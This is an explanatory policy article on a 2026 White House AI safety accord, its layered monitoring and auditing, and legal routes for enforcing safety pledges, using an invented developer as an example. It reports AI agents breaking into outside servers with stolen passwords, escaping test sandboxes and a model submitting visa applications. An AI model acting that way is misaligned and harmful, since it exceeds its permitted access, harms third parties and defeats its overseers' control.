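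4. *An independent committee of the board of directors* receives reports from the first three groups and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for safety.

Some reports, including Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, call the agreement the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Duball describes the same six companies agreeing to the same four points after the same meeting, so this is almost certainly the same accord.

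The clause about break-ins is the most demanding because it concerns what models do, so a company that follows every procedure can still break it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. But none of the four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop. The public still has to rely on each company's own safety framework for such a limit.

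### Following one finding through the system

Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, has signed the accord. During training, one of its agents uses a stolen password to enter another company's server.

| Stage | What should happen | What Corvane decides |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring software records the login and raises an alarm | What the software records, and what counts as alarming |
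| Internal team | Staff confirm the break-in, find out why the controls failed to prevent it and order a repair | Who is on the team, and when a repair is good enough |
| External auditor | The auditor tests whether the controls work | Which auditor to hire, what it may see and what standard it applies |
| Board committee | Directors read the reports and make sure that managers have solved the problem | Which directors sit on the committee, and what makes them independent |
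| Anyone outside | The accord's chain of reports has already ended | Whether to tell anyone, unless another rule requires it |

The auditor assesses only whether the controls are working. It could truthfully report that an alarm rings whenever it is supposed to, even if Corvane has set it to ring only after several break-ins. To conclude that the model is safe, the auditor would also need a standard for judging whether the controls are strict enough.

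The layers also depend on each other. If three independent checks each caught 80% of serious incidents, only 0.8% would escape all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But the internal team and the auditor may examine only what the monitoring software has recorded. In that case, if the software misses 20% of incidents, at least 20% will escape, however good the later checks are. An auditor with its own access to the models and raw logs could find some of the incidents the software missed, which is one argument for embedded evaluators.

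The fourth layer could make a difference when staff know about a danger but managers don't act. According to Duball, The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff security concerns months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A committee that hears directly from the internal team might have learned of those concerns in time. The committee would still need directors willing to overrule the chief executive, and at Meta, Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

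OpenAI already has a safety committee that can halt a release, but the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and its chair does not sit on the company's board. OpenAI could reasonably argue that this arrangement satisfies the accord, or even improves on it, but nobody outside the company is responsible for deciding whether it complies.

A finding may still reach the government in other ways. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law defines these incidents narrowly, so Corvane might not have to report a break-in that injured nobody. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California implements this law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

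The federal government also tests some models itself. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had agreements to evaluate models from Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, including before release. Government testers could find a problem without waiting for the company to report it. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but were not among those companies.

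### What "morally binding" means

Trump told reporters that the accord was "morally binding" and that AI companies should police themselves. This seems to mean that a company that breaks its commitments would be morally at fault and might displease the president. Duball notes that nobody announced a way to enforce the commitments.

Trump said that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who use AI to do harm, but he did not suggest that they would pursue a company for failing to hire an auditor. He also said that it is very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. That is an odd argument for self-policing, since the third layer of the accord depends on outsiders getting into them.

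Moral pressure from a president can still be powerful. His administration buys AI, controls exports of chips and models, and decides whom to investigate, so companies have good reason to stay on good terms with it. The summer's export controls had already kept Anthropic from selling its best models for nearly three weeks. But this pressure depends on the president's priorities, so companies may be able to neglect their promises while they are in favour, and may be punished over something else even if they keep them all.

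According to Mascellino, the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but committed to them regardless. At the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

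### The task force and its deadlines

Five days after the signing, Trump announced a committee to oversee AI policy, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Trump unveils AI task force* that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would lead it. The FTC, chaired by Andrew Ferguson, can act against companies that deceive the public, but Trump had left it off his list of agencies at the signing.

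A State Department spokesman said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that the incident prompted the task force's first "action". The officials formally adopted their charter on 15 October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). They also told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

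That instruction partly fills the gap at the end of Corvane's chain of reports by providing a way to report findings outside the company. But officials issued it after the signing and can withdraw it just as easily. The government also learns from an incident report only what the company has noticed and chosen to describe.

The accord itself contained no dates. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, which agreed to the following:

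| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have a committee of independent directors meet to check that it is complying |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, published on 6 December, that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The pledges also remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding".

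The dates are still an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which included nothing so easy for outsiders to check. By New Year's Day, anyone can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company without an answer will have missed a public deadline.

The order of the deadlines is less reassuring, because each company must hire an auditor a month before it must have standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor might use that month to help write the standards, but it would then be checking its own work. The standards are also internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums and all comply. The last item requires a company only to aim to hold a meeting.

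The deadlines require little new from some signatories. Anthropic already has outside evaluators, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November, and both companies have safety teams. The accord will probably change practices most at the signatories that had the weakest arrangements before it.

### What financial auditing has that the accord lacks

The four layers closely resemble how large companies check their accounts. A listed American company has controls over its spending, internal auditors who test those controls, an outside accounting firm, and an audit committee of independent directors. Five of the six signatories are listed, so their directors know the system well. The main difference is that federal law supports almost every part of the financial version.

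| | Accounts of a listed US company | Safety under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the audit | Federal law requires it | The company promised it |
| Standard the company must meet | Accounting rules from an independent board that the securities regulator, the SEC, recognises | The company's own minimum, plus anything the signatories agree among themselves |
| Who hires the auditor | The board's audit committee | The company |
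| Conflicts of interest | The law bans auditors from selling many other services to the client | The company decides what "independent" means |
| Who checks the auditor | A public board inspects audit firms and can fine or ban them | Nobody |
| What outsiders see | The auditor's opinion, every year | Whatever the company publishes |
| Liability | Investors and the SEC can sue over false accounts | No penalty in the accord; general law may apply |

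People often object that AI companies will choose their own auditors. Companies that publish financial accounts also choose theirs, which creates a conflict of interest, but other rules limit the damage. An accounting firm that reports too favourably on a client may fail an inspection, lose its licence to audit listed companies or face a lawsuit from investors. Corvane's auditor would risk mainly its reputation by doing the same, and it might gain another year's fees.

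Congress added many of these rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after Enron's collapse. Applied to AI, they would complicate some existing arrangements. Accenture, for example, has agreed to evaluate Anthropic while investing alongside it and installing its products for clients. The SEC's independence rules restrict close business relationships between auditors and the companies they audit, so an accounting firm in Accenture's position would probably have to choose between being an auditor and being a business partner.

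Financial auditors must also report some findings outside the company. An auditor that discovers a serious illegal act that managers are not correcting must report it to the board. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the SEC its own report. In the Corvane example, a similar rule would stop the directors from concealing the auditor's warning.

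Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the lack of supervision of auditors a "giant loophole" and asks who will audit them. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would benefit if signatories had to use accredited firms. But experience with financial auditing suggests that she is right to ask. In 2023, the public board's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in about 46% of the audits examined. The figure for all audits is presumably lower, because the inspectors choose some audits for their higher risk. But these were licensed firms applying well-established standards, and new firms judging AI models without such standards will probably make more mistakes.

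Copying the legal rules would not solve everything, because nobody can measure a model's alignment as reliably as an accountant can check a company's claimed cash against its bank statements. Even after eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR's staff could not tell with confidence whether the company had doubled its pace. A statute that required today's tests might force companies to spend money on checks that no longer detect the main dangers. This is the best argument for starting with a short voluntary agreement.

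That approach has some historical support. Many large American companies hired auditors voluntarily before Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s, which gave accountants time to develop methods that the law could later require. But in those years the stock market also boomed and then crashed in 1929, and Congress decided after the crash that voluntary auditing had not protected investors well enough.

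The signatories could adopt some of the missing parts without waiting for a law. Corvane could publish its auditor's name, fees and instructions, and let the auditor tell the task force about any serious problem that is still unsolved after 30 days. Neither step requires agreement on how to measure alignment.

### How people received the accord

The signatories presented the accord as a beginning. Duball quotes Zuckerberg as saying "this isn't the only thing we will ever do". He also stressed the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Huang said there was no conflict between innovation and safety, and that developers were "moving together as one". Amodei was more reserved, repeating that AI has "very real risks" and saying that ways to address them were still under discussion.

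Huang's claim is hard to believe so soon after Amodei asked the industry to slow down. Under competition law, at least, meetings about how to test models are much less risky than an agreement on when to release them.

Supporters of self-regulation were mostly pleased. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the agreement "in many ways a positive step", but added that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered (Londono (2026), *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). The audit firm EY published a briefing by Smith, Link and colleagues (2026), *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*, which encourages directors to oversee AI more actively.

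Twelve days before the signing, Gadinis (2026) proposed a middle course in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*. He argued that AI companies already have internal safety systems but need independent auditing and independent standard-setting, without a regulator that the White House controls. The accord provides independent auditing, at least on paper. The companies still set the standards, and the officials who follow their progress answer to the president.

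Other critics want laws to govern AI developers. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that only "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up Trump's terms to the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

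A few weeks earlier, the sponsors of three state laws had made the case for legislation in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), calling the recent incidents "a warning shot to us all". In Congress, one bill would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. If it passed, it could make the accord's third layer a legal duty. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in the technology had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete.

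Some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence. Better auditing would not satisfy them, because the four layers are meant to make development safer and they want it to stop. An auditor could confirm that every control at Corvane works while Corvane builds something they think no company should build. The accord does not address this objection, and its signatories did not intend it to.

In August 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and found that 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The survey predates the accord and the break-ins of 2026, and its question was about responsible conduct in general, so it is only indirect evidence of whether the public trusts companies to police themselves.

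In the same survey, 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. People who distrust both the companies and the government may be more easily persuaded by an auditor who depends on neither, but under the accord the auditor will depend on the company that hires it.

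## How a broken pledge can be enforced

The White House accord and most other AI pledges carry no penalty for a company that breaks them. A company that misleads customers or investors about its safety practices may still be sued under general law, even if no statute required it to promise anything. California and the European Union have also passed laws that make some of these promises legal requirements.

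| Route | Who can act | What they must show | What they can win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception law | The FTC and state attorneys general; in many states, some private parties | A statement likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them | Court orders, refunds and sometimes penalties |
| Securities law | The SEC and investors | A false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, and often intent or recklessness | Penalties, and compensation for investors' losses |
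| Contract | The other party | A binding promise and a breach | Compensation, and occasionally an order to perform |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | A breach of the law or of the company's own framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The European Commission | A breach of the Act | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Deceptive statements

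The FTC can act against a company whose statements are likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that affects their choices. It doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Most states have similar laws.

Whether a broken pledge can be enforced depends largely on its wording. In the invented Corvane example, the vague pledge expressed little more than an opinion, but the promise that Ashgrove would test every model was a claim that a court could check. If Corvane sold an untested model while that promise was still on its website, it would risk legal action for making a false claim.

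But Corvane could withdraw the promise before acting against it. Deception law punishes companies for misleading people, and a company that publicly withdraws a pledge usually misleads nobody. Anthropic openly rewrote its promise to pause, so the change would be hard to challenge as deceptive. The law also gives companies a reason to keep their pledges vague, since the most specific ones are the easiest to sue over.

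For a first offence, the FTC often gets only an order to stop, and large penalties follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for violating it.

State attorneys general can often seek penalties immediately. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, partly under a deceptive-practices law with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). That case is mostly about harm to users. California's case, filed in November, concerns OpenAI's public statements about how it tests its models.

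### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims about the break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents. The first is that OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning an interference with rights the whole community shares.

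OpenAI's own safety statements are central to the first claim. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in sandboxes strong enough to contain them. He alleges that it actually broke its own internal policies and, in the weeks before the attack, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 cases.

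OpenAI could answer that the safeguards it described existed, and that their failure doesn't prove anyone lied about them. The case would then depend largely on what its staff knew when the company gave its assurances, which is probably why the two sides are already fighting over documents. Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

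In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. The spokesman added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. Other developers have had similar incidents, but this has little bearing on whether OpenAI's statements about its own testing were true.

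The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so a developer that had said nothing about safety could face it too. California has used this law against manufacturers before. After a long case over lead paint, three companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million towards removing the hazard.

Bonta wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of money and profits it gained improperly, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The total penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents against both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. If it counted 100,000 misleading communications, the penalty could reach $500 million. California courts have already taken the second approach in a case over Johnson & Johnson's marketing of pelvic mesh implants, where they counted misleading brochures and other materials one by one and arrived at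 about $302 million.

The case has barely begun, and no court has tested the allegations. In a newsletter six days after filing the suit, Bonta repeated his claim that OpenAI "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

Four nonprofits have used the same law against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Private parties can't collect civil penalties under it and must show that they lost money or property, so the nonprofits ask only for court orders. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they rely heavily on the executives' candid warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly". Because Bonta uses a company's reassurances against it, a cautious lawyer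 might conclude from the two cases that executives should say less about safety, whether to warn or to reassure, which would be bad for everyone else.

### Investors

Securities law becomes more important once a developer sells shares to the public, as Anthropic has done. Investors who bought at a price inflated by a false statement can sue for their losses. They must usually show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. But a company can be liable for an important falsehood in the registration statement it files before a share offering, even if nobody intended to deceive. US law protects many honest forecasts that come with proper warnings, but that statutory protection doesn't cover initial public offerings.

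Companies can be penalized for misleading investors about safety. The SEC sued the Brazilian mining company Vale after one of its dams collapsed in 2019 and killed 270 people. The SEC alleged that Vale had misled investors about the stability of its dams, partly in sustainability reports. Vale paid $55.9 million to settle. Broad statements of principle carry less legal risk. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the company's ethics code, but a federal appeals court rejected the suit in 2017 because the code expressed aspirations.

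Misled investors can seek large sums. Suppose investors buy 50 million Corvane shares at $100 while Corvane falsely says that Ashgrove tests every model. If the price falls to $90 when the truth comes out, they could seek up to $500 million, although most such cases settle for a small fraction of the amount sought.

However, investors sue over lost money, and a broken safety pledge may not cost them any. If Corvane skips its tests, launches early and profits, its shareholders have no losses to sue over until something goes wrong.

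### Contracts and procurement

A public pledge usually isn't a contract, because nobody gave the company anything in return for it. It can become one if a customer writes it into a purchase agreement or a government accepts it as a condition, as California and Delaware did when OpenAI restructured.

The federal False Claims Act gives government buyers an especially strong tool. A supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. Employees who know of the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the proceeds. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.61 million.

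A government agency could make testing by an outside evaluator a condition of payment for each model it buys. This would give the evaluator's work legal weight without a new statute, but it would not cover models that the developer uses only internally.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (California Legislature, *California SB 53*, 2025) requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and then follow it. The framework must cover catastrophic risks, which the act defines partly as foreseeable risks of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

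A developer can owe up to $1 million per violation if it breaks its own framework, fails to report an incident, or misleads the public about compliance, according to Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026). PolicyRisk notes that only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. Employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting a danger, according to Steptoe.

Legislators weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California State Assembly, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith, and narrowed several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. An earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, had tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* puts the maximum penalties under SB 1047 at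 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The company also still writes the promise, and it can change its framework whenever it likes as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic went further and separated its legal duties from its pledges by publishing a compliance framework for SB 53 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Breaking the voluntary policy therefore does not automatically break the law.

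The first public dispute over compliance came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misaligned behaviour that its framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. The ambiguity helps OpenAI, because a reasonable, good-faith reading protects it from a charge of misstating its compliance.

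SB 53 did not help with the Hugging Face break-in. State officials said the attack fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily, and by August it was asking California for a tougher law, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Bonta then based his suit on older laws on unfair competition and nuisance. California appears to have collected no penalties under SB 53 so far.

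Ziosi describes the law as also a way to gather evidence for later policy, by trusting companies to design their own safeguards and giving public bodies the means to verify their claims. The state's annual reports on what it learns begin in 2027, ZwillGen notes. New York and Illinois have passed their own laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so more than one attorney general will soon be able to act when a company breaks its framework.

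### The European code of practice

The EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to meet basic duties since 2 August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm from misuse or loss of control. Independent experts wrote a code of practice to explain how companies could comply, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

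Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories.

Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act applies either way, so by refusing to sign, Meta avoided the code's particular methods but not the Act's duties. A signatory can demonstrate compliance by following the code. A company that refuses has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions from the Commission. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

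The safety chapter covers much of what companies had promised in Seoul. A signatory must adopt a safety framework, define in advance which risks it will accept, and go ahead with a model only if the risks are acceptable. It must also send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model and notify it of serious incidents. As in California, the company sets many of its own thresholds, but here an official can read its reasoning for them and object.

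The Commission has been able to fine these developers since 2 August 2026, but models already on sale a year earlier have until August 2027 to comply. It can also demand information, evaluate a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it in Europe. These powers are four months old, so nobody yet knows how firmly the Commission will use them against an American company that the White House supports.

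### When breaking a promise pays

Suppose Corvane earns $50 billion a year, or about $4.17 billion a month. It has promised to run a safety test that would delay a new model by a month, costing it 5% of that month's revenue, or about $208 million. If it skips the test, it has a 50% chance of paying a penalty.

| Possible penalty | Amount | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| One violation of SB 53 | $1 million | $0.5 million |
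| An investors' claim of $500 million, settled for a tenth | $50 million | $25 million |
| A first violation under SB 1047, with $1 billion of computing | $100 million | $50 million |
| The EU maximum, 3% of turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

By breaking its pledge, Corvane saves more than 400 times the penalty it expects to pay under SB 53. The attorney general would have to prove about 417 separate violations to make the breach unprofitable, if the chance of a penalty stayed the same. The EU's maximum fine would deter Corvane even if the chance of paying it were only 14%, though regulators rarely impose the maximum.

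The example understates what the law can do, because a court can also order a company to change its conduct. If a judge barred Corvane from releasing the model until Ashgrove had tested it, the delay would cost Corvane $208 million after all, and defying the order could lead to much heavier penalties. Bonta's request for such orders may matter more to OpenAI than his request for $2,500 per violation. But courts are slow. Musk sued OpenAI in August 2024 and got a verdict in May 2026, by which time several generations of models had been released and replaced.

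### Reputation, staff and permission to operate

Companies also keep promises because they fear consequences outside court, such as losing customers. But there is little evidence that customers punish AI companies for breaking pledges. OpenAI has revised most of its founding promises and still serves about a billion people. Business customers may care more, since they ask suppliers detailed questions about security, but there is no public list of those that have left a supplier over a broken pledge.

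Staff have more influence, because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on aligning superintelligence. Fortune later reported that the team never received it. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike's departure embarrassed the company and strengthened a competitor, but it didn't make OpenAI keep its promise.

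Employees don't always use their influence for restraint. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many owned stakes that would have become worthless if the company collapsed. Staff with valuable shares may do little to enforce a pledge that would lower the share price.

The most serious consequence is losing permission to operate. In October 2023 a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis a year later. Cruise also paid about $2 million in federal fines, which mattered far less than losing its permits. Frontier developers in the United States have no comparable licence to lose.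 The government can still stop sales, as the export controls on Anthropic's models showed, but those controls followed a dispute over a security flaw, not a broken pledge.

### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

Two older industries tried to police themselves after disasters, with different results. In 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on pollution, safety and openness that every member had to adopt.

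King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used federal data on toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector were more likely to join. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox argue that weak enforcement attracted companies that wanted the programme's reputation without doing the work it required. In the 1990s the programme didn't require independent checks of members' performance, and the trade association that ran it hadn't expelled any company for falling short.

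Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later found, in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, that the programme did reduce accidents at members' plants, by roughly two-thirds. A plausible reason it worked better on accidents than on pollution is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while the neighbours suffer most of the harm from pollution. If the same holds for AI, companies will be better at keeping promises that protect their own weights and servers than promises that protect everybody else.

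In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how the institute sends teams of experienced engineers to inspect each plant, then rates it. It keeps the ratings confidential but announces them at a private meeting of the operators' chief executives, where a poor rating is humiliating.

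The institute could also turn to others for help. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators had slept on duty. The institute, which had criticised the plant's management for years, then told the owner's directors that their recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Rees concludes that the institute's quiet pressure worked partly because the regulator backed it.

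Safety at American plants improved markedly in the following years. The regulator also tightened its rules over the same period, so the institute wasn't responsible for all of the improvement, but Rees shows in detail how it changed what operators did.

| Condition | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's accident threatens the rest | Partly | Strongly | Increasingly |
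| Companies compete for customers | Yes | Very little at first | Intensely |
| Peers or outsiders inspect every member | No | Yes | Only at some companies |
| A regulator can shut down a dangerous operation | Sometimes | Yes | In Europe, it can withdraw a model |
| People agree on how to measure safety | For emissions | Largely | No |

Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has an important advantage in that its few companies share a strong interest in avoiding a disaster. After the Hugging Face break-in, legislators were angry at other companies as well as OpenAI. An industry institute would have so few members that it could easily inspect them all.

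The biggest difference between the nuclear and AI industries is competition. Most nuclear operators were regional monopolies when they founded the institute, so an engineer from one could study another's plant without helping a rival win customers. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from METR's November report because it might help competitors. The accord's auditors will face the same problem. Independent inspectors who work for no developer could reduce it, but they would need the authority to see everything and a regulator to report to when a company ignores them.

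Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators must also help pay for accidents at each other's plants if the damage exceeds the plant's own insurance. The maximum contribution is more than $150 million per reactor, so each operator has a financial reason to want the others inspected. AI developers have no such arrangement, and ordinary insurance may not provide one. In share-offering documents quoted by the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Anthropic warned investors about how much harm a catastrophic AI incident could cause. The nonprofits summarise the warning as meaning that the harm might be too great for the entire insurance industry to cover.
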